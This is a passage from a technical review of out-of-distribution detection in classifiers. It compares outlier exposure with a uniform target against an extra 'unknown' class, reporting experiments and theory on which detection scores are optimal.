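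They anticipated the main theoretical objection, that the extra class might recognise only inputs whose features align with its own weights, and answered it with experiments. The table gives FPR95, here the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, abstention class | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, abstention class |
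|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.8% | 2.0% | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 12.1% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 9.3% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 17.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 23.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.7% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 13.3% |

The abstention class leads by a wide margin on scenes. With CIFAR-100, OE has the higher average AUROC on both house numbers and noise, but the differences are well within the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 12 and 15 points.

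Thulasidasan and colleagues took the OE figures from the original OE paper instead of training an OE network themselves. They used the same network architecture, but differences in the training recipe may explain part of the gap. Also, none of the four test sets is near-OOD. The abstention class reached an AUROC of 97.6% on Tiny ImageNet with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, but there they compared it with methods that used no training outliers.

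Results were more mixed in the text experiments. Each classifier trained with Wikipedia text as its outliers, and the abstention class had a lower FPR95 than OE in ten of fifteen comparisons, including all five for the newsgroup classifier. For a film-review sentiment classifier, FPR95 on restaurant reviews fell from 11.3% with OE to under 0.1% with the abstention class, but on picture captions it rose from 33.0% to 70.9%. For a classifier of short questions, FPR95 on the captions was 0.3% with OE and 8.3% with the abstention class.

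The network caught almost every restaurant review but missed the captions, a different kind of unfamiliar text. Critics of the extra class predict this kind of failure. It may have happened because short captions look less like Wikipedia than long reviews do, though Thulasidasan and colleagues did not test this.

### Harder training outliers

Training an extra-class network on an outlier it already recognises has little effect, and a random sample of web pictures may soon consist mostly of such easy cases.

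Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, deal with this by choosing outliers that are still difficult for the network, which they call outlier mining. Before each pass through the training data, their algorithm draws 400,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images and uses the current network to compute the extra-class probability of each. It sorts the pictures from lowest probability to highest, skips the first fraction q and trains on the next 100,000.

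Skipping matters because the pictures that look least like outliers may show known classes. Using separate pictures from the same collection, Chen and colleagues chose a q of 0.125 for CIFAR-10, which skips the first 50,000 pictures, and 0.5 for CIFAR-100, which skips 200,000. With CIFAR-100, skipping nothing raised the share of test outliers that the detector accepted from 32.3% to 44.4%. For a house-number classifier, whose classes hardly appear in the collection, skipping nothing worked best.

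The plain version, NTOM, uses the mined images unchanged. ATOM also slightly alters half the outliers in each batch to make the network mistake them for ID images. The table gives averages over six sets of test outliers. FPR95 here is the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

| Method | Training outliers | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
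|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE, uniform target | random | 3.7% | 98.8% | 49.2% | 88.1% |
| Extra class | random, half altered | 2.7% | 99.1% | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Extra class (NTOM) | mined | 1.9% | 99.3% | 36.9% | 92.6% |
| Extra class (ATOM) | mined, half altered | 1.7% | 99.2% | 32.3% | 93.1% |

With random outliers on CIFAR-100, the extra class has a slightly worse FPR95 than OE and a slightly better AUROC. Switching to mined outliers lowers its FPR95 by 19 points, so most of ATOM's lead on CIFAR-100 seems to come from the choice of outliers. Chen and colleagues did not try mined outliers with a uniform target, which might have helped as much. They also gave the outlier loss twice as much weight in their own method as in OE, and ran each experiment only once.

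Chen and colleagues also tested ROWL, an earlier method with a background class. It wrongly accepted 25.0% of the outliers with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and 93.4% with CIFAR-100. They trained it with only 5,000 outliers for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100, to keep the background class the same size as each known class. ROWL also makes a yes-or-no decision with no graded score, so users cannot adjust a threshold to catch more outliers. ROWL alone is a poor test of the extra class, because ATOM uses the same kind of class with many more outliers and a graded score.

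All six test sets consist of house numbers, textures or scenes, so these results are weak evidence about unfamiliar objects that resemble the known classes. An extra class alone also does not protect against deliberate attack. When the researchers made small changes to the outliers' pixels to fool each detector, NTOM and OE both accepted 99.9% of the altered outliers on CIFAR-10. ATOM, which was trained on altered outliers, accepted 20.6%.

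### Apple leaves

A much more striking result for the extra class comes from *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), which compared six methods on photographs of apple leaves. The classifier labels each leaf as healthy or as having one of four diseases. Shah used 8,527 of the 15,675 images for training. The training outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because ordinary ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. Shah tested the detectors on images of cars, textures and flowers from three other datasets.

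| Method | Outliers in training | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, scored by MSP | no | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes/no output for each class | no | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| OE, uniform target | yes | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class | yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Energy fine-tuning trains the network to produce small logits on outliers and large ones on leaves, and scores each input by the combined size of its logits. The extra class beats even this method by a wide margin without lowering accuracy on the leaves. Shah nevertheless excludes the extra class from the ranking and calls it "an upper bound of sorts" because it assumes a known and labelled source of outliers.

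Calling the extra class an upper bound is hard to defend, because a true upper bound would come from training on the cars, textures and flowers themselves. The extra class was trained on the same 1,600 pictures as OE and energy fine-tuning, and all three methods need to know only that each picture is an outlier. Shah acknowledges that the training outliers are separate from the test sets but argues that the extra class benefits from including outliers from the start. This difference matters in practice, because OE can improve an already trained classifier, but it doesn't give the extra class any advance knowledge of the test data.

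A better reason for caution about the size of the gap is that the two networks were trained differently. Shah trained the extra-class network from general ImageNet weights, because adding a class disrupted the features of the existing leaf classifier. The OE network started from that leaf classifier and trained at a much lower learning rate, so it could change its features less. Shah also tried training OE from the start, but it did not converge stably.

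The extra-class network also gives each class its own yes/no output and loss, while OE uses a softmax. Even without outliers in training, switching from softmax to separate outputs raised AUROC by 27 points on cars and 38 on flowers, so some of the extra class's lead may come from this switch. The separate outputs also mean that "unknown" doesn't compete with the known classes for probability, as it does in the usual extra-class setup.

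Energy fine-tuning started from the same leaf classifier as OE and still reached 95.2% on flowers, so the starting point probably doesn't explain all of OE's deficit. Shah's figures are too imprecise to break the gap down further, because the study reports two different AUROCs for the ordinary classifier on flowers, 41.5% in the main results and 58% in a later analysis.

The task may also be unusually easy for an extra class. All the known classes are close-up photographs of apple leaves, so the network can do well on these tests by learning to separate leaves from everything else. Shah mentions plants of other crops as a likely source of errors in orchards, but the tests contain no leaves from other crops and no unfamiliar apple diseases. Those would be a harder test of whether the extra class generalises.

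### Road scenes

A comparison from self-driving research used the same outliers for both targets. The task was semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of a street photograph. Cityscapes, a standard collection of such photographs, contains "void" pixels that belong to none of the classes.

Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, used these void pixels as training outliers in two ways. One network learned to maximise the entropy of its output on them, which has the same optimum as a uniform target. The other learned "void" as an extra class, and the score for that class was used to detect anomalies. The researchers tested both on street scenes with unexpected objects, including animals and furniture pasted into Cityscapes images and real objects placed on the road.

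The table gives average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged pixels that belong to anomalies, averaged over thresholds. Random scores would get only 0.3% on the real objects because those objects are so small.

| Test set | Ordinary training, scored by entropy | Entropy maximisation | Void class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects (Lost & Found) | 2.9% | 1.7% | 10.3% |
| Pasted objects (Static) | 15.4% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
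| Pasted web images, March 2019 | 23.6% | 33.8% | 52.9% |
| Pasted web images, June 2019 | 23.8% | 43.9% | 56.8% |

The void class performed best on all four sets. On real objects, entropy maximisation had lower average precision than even ordinary training. A Bayesian network that never saw an outlier came close to the void class on every set, with 9.8% on the real objects. However, the void class was less accurate at segmenting ordinary street scenes. Its accuracy, measured by the overlap between predicted and true areas, was 70.4%, compared with 79.0% for entropy maximisation and 80.3% for ordinary training.

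The void class may also have benefited from the similarity between Lost & Found images and Cityscapes, which share the same camera set-up. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a later benchmark, attributes the class's strong results on Lost & Found to this similarity. But Blum and colleagues found that the class also raised many false alarms in Lost & Found scenes that looked different from Cityscapes, such as industrial areas and large car parks.

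Void pixels also make poor training outliers for a uniform target. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) reports that training on them lowered AUROC by five points, to 88%, and the area under the precision–recall curve by 29 points, to 17%. The network became more uncertain about unexpected objects, but also about many ordinary parts of the scene. The researchers instead used COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects. Training on outliers does not have to reduce segmentation accuracy. *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (2021), which used noisy negative images, reports the best results on the pasted objects by a large margin, without the drop in segmentation accuracy seen in the leading entry on Lost & Found.

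Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, made much better outliers for an extra class. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90 categories, including penguins and sofas. An image generator added these objects to real street photographs, either in place of a known object or on a free stretch of road. A second model then checked each result and drew an accurate box around the object. The researchers used these images to fine-tune object detectors, which find objects and draw boxes around them, and gave the detectors one additional class for everything unusual.

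The extra class transferred to real anomalies that the detectors had never seen. The table shows average precision for one of the detectors on real photographs. These scores measure how well the detector places and labels boxes, so they cannot be compared with the pixel scores above.

| Training outliers | Road obstacles | Mixed anomalies from the web | Lost & Found | Known objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
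| None | 12.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 40.4% |
| A quarter of the synthetic images | 46.4% | 26.1% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| All synthetic images | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.2% | 38.7% |

When the detector is trained without outliers, it has no "unknown" label, so Ilyas and colleagues counted all its boxes as anomalies. Training it with the full set of outliers lowers its score on known objects by less than two points.

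The researchers also tested whether the detector had simply memorised categories that appear in the tests. They removed all 20 overlapping categories from the training outliers and restored the original images. Average precision fell by no more than 1.5 points on any of the three tests. With another detector, average precision fell by 3.6 points on Lost & Found, but removing 20 categories that do not appear in the tests lowered it more, by 4.1 points. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from having less variety in the training outliers.

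Cityscapes void pixels are whatever the annotators left over, and they may have little in common with an animal or a box on the road. The synthetic outliers, by contrast, are whole, varied objects, accurately labelled and placed where a dangerous obstacle might appear. Replacing the accurate labels with the original, looser boxes cut average precision on road obstacles from 46.9% to 1.3%. Leaving some of the painted objects unlabelled also hurt performance, because the detector then learned to treat them as background.

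The extra class may have a separate advantage in object detection. A uniform target only affects how a detector classifies a box, so it can't help if the detector never draws one around the unfamiliar object. An extra class trains the detector to draw that box. Ilyas and colleagues did not train a version with a uniform target, so their study can't measure how much this matters. In 2025, Isaac-Medina and Breckon raised the concern that an additional class may not generalise when they presented *Dream-Box*, another method for detecting unfamiliar objects. Ilyas and colleagues present their results as evidence against that concern.

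Another of their results suggests that this concern has some merit. As fine-tuning went from one pass through the data to four, performance on known objects improved, but average precision on Lost & Found fell from 36.1% to 27.5%. The extra class may gradually have become more specific to the synthetic objects, and stopping early preserved more of its ability to recognise real ones.

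## The case that the target matters little

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that the extra class and the uniform target differ less than they appear to, because both train a network to estimate the probability that an input is in-distribution (ID) and the probability of each known class if the input is ID. The network's outputs combine these probabilities differently under the two targets, but changing the score can remove much of that difference.

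### Familiar inputs and clear classes

Write x for an input, y for its class, i for ID and o for out-of-distribution (OOD). Suppose that a share p(i) of the training inputs are ID and the remaining share p(o) are training outliers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is ID is

p(i|x) = 1 / (1 + (p(o)/p(i)) × (p(x|o)/p(x|i)))

where p(x|i) and p(x|o) measure how common inputs like x are in each source. If inputs like x are four times as common among the ID images as among the outliers, and training uses equal numbers of both, p(i|x) is 80%.

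The other quantity, p(y|x,i), is the probability that x belongs to class y, assuming x is ID. It can be low even for a familiar input. A blurred photograph that could be of either a cat or a dog may have a p(i|x) close to 100%, while its most probable class has a probability of only 50%.

When the test outliers come from the same source as the training outliers, no score detects them better than p(i|x). Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues explain this in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) using the Neyman–Pearson lemma. By this lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio p(x|o)/p(x|i) catches the most outliers at any given false-alarm rate. Since p(i|x) falls as this ratio rises, both rank the inputs equally well. The ratio does not depend on how the ID images divide into classes.

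The proportion of outliers in the training data doesn't affect this ranking either. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) show in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that changing the proportion multiplies the odds of being ID by the same factor for every input. Doubling the number of outliers therefore lowers every p(i|x) between 0 and 1 but leaves the inputs in the same order.

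### The ideal output under each target

Imagine that the same input x turns up many times in training, sometimes as a labelled ID image and sometimes as an outlier. Call the average of its targets t. The average cross-entropy loss is then −Σ t_k log p_k, where p_k is the network's output for class k. This exceeds its value at p = t by

Σ t_k log(t_k / p_k)

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between t and p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals t. The ideal network therefore outputs the average target.

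With an extra class, x is ID in a share p(i|x) of its appearances, and its label is then class k with probability p(k|x,i). In its other appearances, all the probability in the target is on the extra class. The average is

p_k = p(i|x) p(k|x,i) for each known class k

p_{K+1} = 1 − p(i|x)

With a uniform target, the ID appearances contribute the same amount as before, but each outlier appearance adds 1/K to every known class. The average is

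p_k = p(i|x) p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K

Suppose the known classes are cat, dog and truck, and an image has a 60% probability of being ID. If it is ID, the probabilities of the three classes are 50%, 30% and 20%. The table gives the ideal outputs.

| Target for outliers | Cat | Dog | Truck | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 30% | 18% | 12% | 40% |
| Uniform | 43.3% | 31.3% | 25.3% | no such output |

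The uniform-target network divides the 40% for "unknown" equally among the three known classes. Anyone with the ideal extra-class network can do the same division to get the uniform-target network's output. They can also recover p(y|x,i) by dividing the extra-class network's known-class probabilities by their sum.

The conversion cannot be reversed. An image that is certainly ID, with class probabilities of 43.3%, 31.3% and 25.3%, would produce the same uniform-target output as the image in the table. It is therefore impossible to tell from the output alone whether the uncertainty is about the class or about whether the image is ID.

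Meinke and colleagues derive the uniform-target formula differently. They assume that an outlier carries no information about the K known classes, so each class has probability 1/K, and then average over the cases in which x is ID and OOD. They use the formula to join a classifier to a separate network that estimates p(i|x). The formula also limits the classifier's confidence when p(i|x) is low. With ten classes and a p(i|x) of 10%, no class can receive more than 19%, however clearly the image resembles one of them.

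### Three scores

Let m be the highest value of p(y|x,i), which is the probability of the most likely class if x is ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare three scores, all of which are higher for more familiar inputs:

| Score | Ideal value | Calculation from an extra-class network |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | p(i|x) | one minus the extra class's probability |
| s2 | p(i|x) × m | highest known-class probability |
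| s3 | p(i|x) × m + (1 − p(i|x))/K | highest known-class probability, plus 1/K of the extra class's probability |

Outlier Exposure (OE) implicitly uses the score s3, which is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of an ideal network trained with a uniform target. For the image in the previous table, an extra-class network gives an s3 of 30% + 40%/3, or 43.3%, which matches the uniform-target network's MSP. A network with a separate yes/no output can also supply all three scores, because it estimates p(i|x) and p(y|x,i) directly.

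Thulasidasan et al. and Chen et al. scored their extra-class networks by s1, while Dhamija et al. used s2. These earlier studies could therefore reach different conclusions about the extra class even if all their networks had learned the same thing.

The score s2 is the product p(i|x) × m, the probability that x is ID and the predicted class is correct, so it treats any prediction on an outlier as wrong. The score s3 adds the probability that x is an outlier and the prediction is correct by chance, as if every outlier had a true label picked at random from the K known classes.

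This credit is never more than 1/K. With 100 classes, s2 and s3 can rank two inputs differently only if the inputs' s2 values differ by less than one percentage point. If every input has an unmistakable class, so that m is always 1, all three scores give the same ranking.

### When the scores disagree

A ten-class classifier might receive two inputs, A and B. Input A is a blurred photograph that is almost certainly in-distribution (ID) but could show any of several animals. Input B is probably an outlier, but if it is ID, it is almost certainly a truck.

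| Input | p(i|x) | m | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar but unclear | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| B, doubtful but truck-like | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Input A is more familiar than B under s1, but less familiar under s2 and s3. With a threshold of 0.35, a detector using s2 or s3 would reject A, the in-distribution photograph, and accept B, the probable outlier. The same extra-class network could produce all these numbers.

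With only two classes, the credit for lucky guesses is larger, and s2 and s3 can also disagree with each other.

| Input | p(i|x) | m | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.585 | 0.760 |

Input C is certainly ID, so s3 adds nothing to its score. Input D has a 35% chance of being an outlier, and s3 counts half of that chance as a correct prediction, which adds 17.5 points and moves D well above C.

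The weight given to outliers in training can also change the order under s2 and s3, but not under s1. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the outlier loss by 0.5, which has the same effect as using one outlier for every two ID images. If the weight behind A and B were ten times higher, the odds that each is ID would fall to a tenth, and p(i|x) would be about 0.47 for A and 0.06 for B. A would then rank above B on all three scores, with an s2 of 0.14 against 0.06 and an s3 of 0.19 against 0.15. A weight close to zero makes p(i|x) close to 1 for almost every input, so s2 and s3 reduce to the confidence of an ordinary classifier.

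### Choosing a score

The best score depends on which errors the user wants to avoid. The score s1 is optimal for a user who only wants to separate ID inputs from outliers and whose training outliers are representative. But accepting A means accepting a prediction with at most a 30% chance of being right, which many users would rather reject.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, study a classifier that can reject inputs and assign a cost to each kind of error. They prove that the best rule adds the classifier's expected error on x, assuming x is ID, to a multiple of the ratio p(x|o)/p(x|i), and rejects x if the total is too high. The multiple depends on the costs and on how common outliers are. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*,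 derive a rule of the same form.

In one simple case, this rule is equivalent to a threshold on s2. Suppose that every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, whether the input is ID or an outlier, and that every rejection carries a penalty of c. The expected penalty for classifying x is then 1 − p(i|x) × m, because the answer is right only if x is ID and the predicted class is correct. The system should classify x when this is less than c, that is, when s2 is greater than 1 − c. The same argument would lead to s3 only if a prediction on an outlier had a 1/K chance of counting as correct, which is hard to justify for an image that shows none of the known classes.

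Franc and colleagues use synthetic data to illustrate the benefit of combining the ratio p(x|o)/p(x|i) with the classifier's expected error. They required each detector to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and no more than 20% of outliers, and then measured the classification error on the ID inputs it accepted. The error was 15.7% with the ratio alone and 13.3% with the best combination. Expected error alone could not meet the two requirements. AUROC was 0.88 for both the ratio and the combination, so it does not reflect the improvement.

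### Coins and poker chips

The choice of target does matter in one situation, even for an ideal network. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. The national side has a different design for each country, while the other side is the same for all of them. Half of each country's training photographs show the common side, and the training outliers are poker chips.

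A coin's national side identifies its country with certainty, but its common side gives no information about the country. The ideal output for a photograph of the common side is therefore 1/K for each of the K countries. With a uniform target, this is also the ideal output for a poker chip. Because the average target is the same for both, training does not teach the network to distinguish the common side of a familiar coin from a chip.

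An extra class easily separates coins from chips, because it gets a probability of 0 for either side of a coin and 1 for a chip. The table gives the ideal scores with 20 countries.

| Photograph | p(i|x) | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common side | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Poker chip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The paper's appendix has a misprint here. It gives the chip a p(i|x) of 1 and an s3 score of 1, but p(i|x) should be 0, which makes the s3 score 1/K.

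If half of the test coins also show the common side, s1 and s2 both reach an AUROC of 100%. With s3, every coin showing the common side ties with every chip, so the AUROC is only 75%. To accept 95% of the coins, a detector that uses s3 must also accept all the chips. Training with an extra class does not prevent this if the user scores the network by s3, because s3 mixes the two kinds of uncertainty again.

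In this example s2 works, but with little margin for error. Suppose a real network gives a chip a 90% probability of being unknown and assigns the remaining 10% to a single country. The chip's s2 score is then 0.10, twice that of the common side. Its s1 score is also 0.10, but the common side's is 1, so s1 still separates them by a wide margin.

Narasimhan and colleagues describe a related problem with ordinary classifiers. If all the known classes are equally probable for an input, the maximum softmax probability is one divided by the number of known classes, regardless of how probable the unknown class is. In that case, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability can't take the unknown class into account.

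Real classification tasks are rarely as ambiguous as the coin example, but some come close. For example, two diseases might look identical in one kind of scan but different in another. A doctor who gets a uniform output would want to know whether the scan shows one of those two diseases or something outside the training data.

### Energy-based training

The coin example shows that the probabilities from a uniform-target network can lack information about p(i|x). Bitterwolf and colleagues also use it to show that the overall level of the network's logits may not supply the missing information. The uniform-target loss depends only on the probabilities, which don't change with this level, so the loss doesn't train the network to use different levels for coins and chips.

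Energy-based training, the method that came second to the extra class in Shah's study of apple leaves, does control this level. It gives each input an energy,

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

where z_k is the logit of class k. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) fine-tunes a classifier to have low energy on ID inputs and high energy on outliers, while the usual cross-entropy loss continues to train the class probabilities. The method penalises ID inputs with an energy above a limit m_in and outliers with an energy below a higher limit m_out.

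Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the ideal energy for an input that could come from either source. The penalties are squared, so between the two limits the expected penalty is proportional to

p(i|x) (E − m_in)² + (1 − p(i|x)) (m_out − E)²

Setting the derivative with respect to E to zero gives

E = p(i|x) m_in + (1 − p(i|x)) m_out

The ideal energy is therefore a weighted average of the two limits. If the limits are −20 and −5, input A from the ten-class example has an energy of −18.5 and input B an energy of −11. Energy falls as p(i|x) rises, so ranking inputs by increasing energy gives the same order as ranking them by decreasing s1. The class probabilities don't constrain the energy, because the network can set the overall level of its logits separately from the differences between them.

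An ideal energy-based detector would therefore distinguish the poker chips from the common sides of the coins. It has no extra class and the same number of outputs as an OE network, but it ranks inputs in the same order as an extra-class network scored by s1. So the number of outputs is a poor guide to how a detector will rank inputs.

### From ideal networks to real ones

These derivations describe a perfect classifier for a given set of training outliers, but even a perfect classifier can fail on other outliers. Suppose an unfamiliar image resembles the ID data very little and the training outliers even less, so that p(x|i) is 1,000 times p(x|o). If training used equal numbers of ID images and outliers, p(i|x) is 99.9%, and a detector that uses s1 will confidently accept the image.

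The uniform target does not remove this problem, because its ideal output depends on the same p(i|x). Its implicit score, s3, also depends on how clearly the image belongs to one class. If the most likely of ten classes has a probability of 30%, s3 is at most about 0.30, and the detector may still reject the image. A classifier with an extra class can provide the same protection by using s2, which is also about 0.30 in this case. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 as the "safest option" when the user does not know what outliers to expect, though they leave open whether s3 is fundamentally better in some situations. Neither score helps if the unfamiliar image strongly resembles one known class, as a bus might resemble a truck.

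More general theory offers limited reassurance about unseen outliers. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that no method can reliably learn to detect them in some settings, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable in some practical settings. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly means that one amount of data is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition.

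The derivation of the ideal outputs treats each input as if it appeared many times with different targets, but most training images are unique. A real network therefore has to infer the average target from similar images, and its architecture and training procedure determine which images it treats as similar. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that networks can approach the ideal arbitrarily slowly and that each method can have its own biases.

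The gradient argument can therefore be correct even though the two targets have similar ideal outputs. An extra-class network and a uniform-target network could both fit their training outliers almost perfectly and still give different answers on an unfamiliar image.

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two other methods have equivalent ideal solutions. Ranking images by their density in the ID data gives the same order as ranking them with an ideal network trained to distinguish ID images from random noise. When they tried both methods on CIFAR-10, using a variational autoencoder to estimate density, each separated CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise perfectly, but their results on other images differed widely. The density estimate had an AUROC of 21.0% on house numbers and 83.0% on photographs of classrooms, while the noise detector had 71.2% and 34.7%. The gaps between the extra class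 and the uniform target were much smaller when the researchers trained both in the same way and compared them on the same score.

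## The case for softer or more detailed targets

The uniform target and the single extra class both treat every training outlier the same way, whether it shows a school bus, a penguin or an apron. But a school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, and a uniform target discards that resemblance. A single extra class groups things that have little in common. Some researchers have therefore tried to put more information into the target, either by softening the network's own prediction for each outlier or by dividing the outliers among several extra classes.

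### How AOE sets its targets

Wan and colleagues chose the softer target. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), divides an outlier's logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, and higher temperatures bring it closer to uniform without changing the ranking of the classes.

Suppose a network that knows trucks, dogs and cats receives a school bus and produces logits of (4, 1, 0).

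| Target | Truck | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (the network's own prediction) | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| T = 2 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| T = 4 | 54.3% | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| T = 10 | 41.5% | 30.7% | 27.8% |
| Uniform | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Each training step works as follows:

1. The network computes logits for a batch of labelled images and a batch of outliers.
2. It divides the outlier logits by the current T and applies the softmax, which gives a target q for each outlier.
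3. The loss adds three parts: the usual cross-entropy on the labelled images, the gap between q and the uniform distribution, and the gap between the network's actual output p and q.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights and T, keeping T between 1 and 10.

At test time the network ignores T, so AOE costs no more to run than OE.

In the "joint" version, the algorithm adjusts the weights and T together to reduce the whole loss. The second part of the loss favours a high T, while the third favours a T close to 1. In the "alternating" version, the algorithm first adjusts T to bring q closer to uniform, then holds q fixed while it adjusts the weights. Raising T always brings q closer to uniform, so with enough steps T would reach its limit of 10. How soft the target stays therefore depends partly on how quickly T moves. In the training runs that Wan and colleagues plot, T settled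 between 1.5 and 2 and then slowly fell, whatever its starting value, but the starting value still had a significant effect on the final results.

The softened target pushes the output towards uniform more weakly than a uniform target does. When q is fixed, the gradient for each logit is p_k − q_k. For the bus at T = 2, this is about (0.20, −0.12, −0.08), compared with (0.60, −0.29, −0.32) for a uniform target. The gradient is zero only when p and q are equal, which for any T above 1 requires all the logits to be equal. A network trained only on the bus would therefore keep drifting towards a uniform output, because each new target would be softer than the last prediction. Training on labelled trucks pushes the other way, and a weaker push from the outliers leaves more of the bus's resemblance to a truck in the output.

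Giving outliers less weight in OE would have a similar effect. With a third of the weight, the uniform target's gradient for the bus would be about (0.20, −0.10, −0.11), close to AOE's. The two methods differ more for outliers that the network confidently misclassifies. With logits of (8, 1, 0), the alternating version at T = 2 pushes the truck logit down only 7% as hard as a uniform target does, so it corrects the network least where it is most wrong. The joint version avoids this because the second part of its loss, a uniform target applied to the softened prediction, also acts on the weights.

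### The over-softening argument

Wan and colleagues argue that uniform targets cause "over-softening", which means that they erase too much of the difference between the known classes. One training step with a uniform target changes the gap between two logits from z_i − z_j to

(z_i − z_j) − η(p_i − p_j)

where η is the learning rate. The class with the higher logit also has the higher probability, so a small enough step always narrows the gap.

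To connect this with detection, they define the separation Δ as the average MSP of ID inputs minus the average MSP of outliers. They then derive an upper bound:

Δ ≤ 1/(1 + exp(−μ_i)) − 1/(1 + a) − a v²/(2(1 + a)²) + R, with a = (K − 1) exp(−μ_o)

Here μ_i and μ_o are the average gaps between the two highest logits for ID inputs and for outliers, v² is the variance of that gap among outliers, and R stands for the remaining terms. Wan and colleagues interpret the bound as a trade-off in which narrowing the gap for outliers increases the separation at first, but narrowing it too far makes the v² term counteract that gain.

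An upper bound can't establish this, because it only limits how large the separation can be. If a change in training lowered the bound from 0.9 to 0.8, the actual separation could still rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

The bound also gives no reason to prefer softer targets. Without R, it is highest when μ_o is zero, which means the two highest logits are equal for every outlier. The second term is then 1/K, its lowest possible value, and the v² term disappears because a gap that is never negative and averages zero has no variance. The same conclusion follows without the formula, because no MSP can be lower than 1/K. For any set of ID scores, the separation is therefore greatest when every outlier gets a uniform output.

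The proof also has a weakness. To obtain the v² term, it needs a lower bound on the average outlier score, but it replaces one quantity with a larger one, which is the wrong direction for a lower bound. It moves the difference into R without bounding R.

A second theorem shows that the softened target narrows the gap between the top two logits by less than a uniform target does. This is correct, as the bus example illustrates, but it doesn't show that a wider gap improves detection. A result in the appendix compares each target with the "true" relationship between an outlier and the known classes, defined as the network's own prediction plus a little random noise. A target made from the same prediction therefore has a built-in advantage over a uniform one in this comparison.

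These theorems leave out a more plausible argument for AOE. Buses and trucks share many features, so training the network to be uncertain about buses may also make it less confident about trucks. Training it less strongly towards uncertainty might preserve its confidence on trucks and so widen the separation between ID inputs and outliers. Whether this happens, and whether the benefit extends to unfamiliar outliers, is an empirical question.

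### AOE compared with OE

The table gives results for the joint version with a standard network, ResNet-18, on the OpenOOD benchmark. The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs.

| Known classes | Test outliers | FPR95, OE | FPR95, AOE | AUROC, OE | AUROC, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 19.84 ± 0.95 | 17.44 ± 0.05 | 94.82 | 95.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 13.13 ± 0.53 | 10.62 ± 1.50 | 96.00 | 97.04 |
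| CIFAR-100 | near | 30.73 ± 0.11 | 30.09 ± 0.21 | 88.30 | 88.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 54.82 ± 2.79 | 46.12 ± 2.26 | 81.41 | 86.04 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 52.55 ± 0.51 | 50.83 ± 0.14 | 84.51 | 85.57 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 35.18 ± 0.63 | 33.08 ± 0.53 | 88.21 | 89.24 |

AOE is ahead in every row, although OCL, the extra-class method, has a higher AUROC in two of the six. Most of AOE's reductions in FPR95 are between 0.5 and 2.5 points. The exception is CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images, where FPR95 falls by 8.7 points. The abstract reports this reduction as 9.11 points because it uses the better version of AOE for each test.

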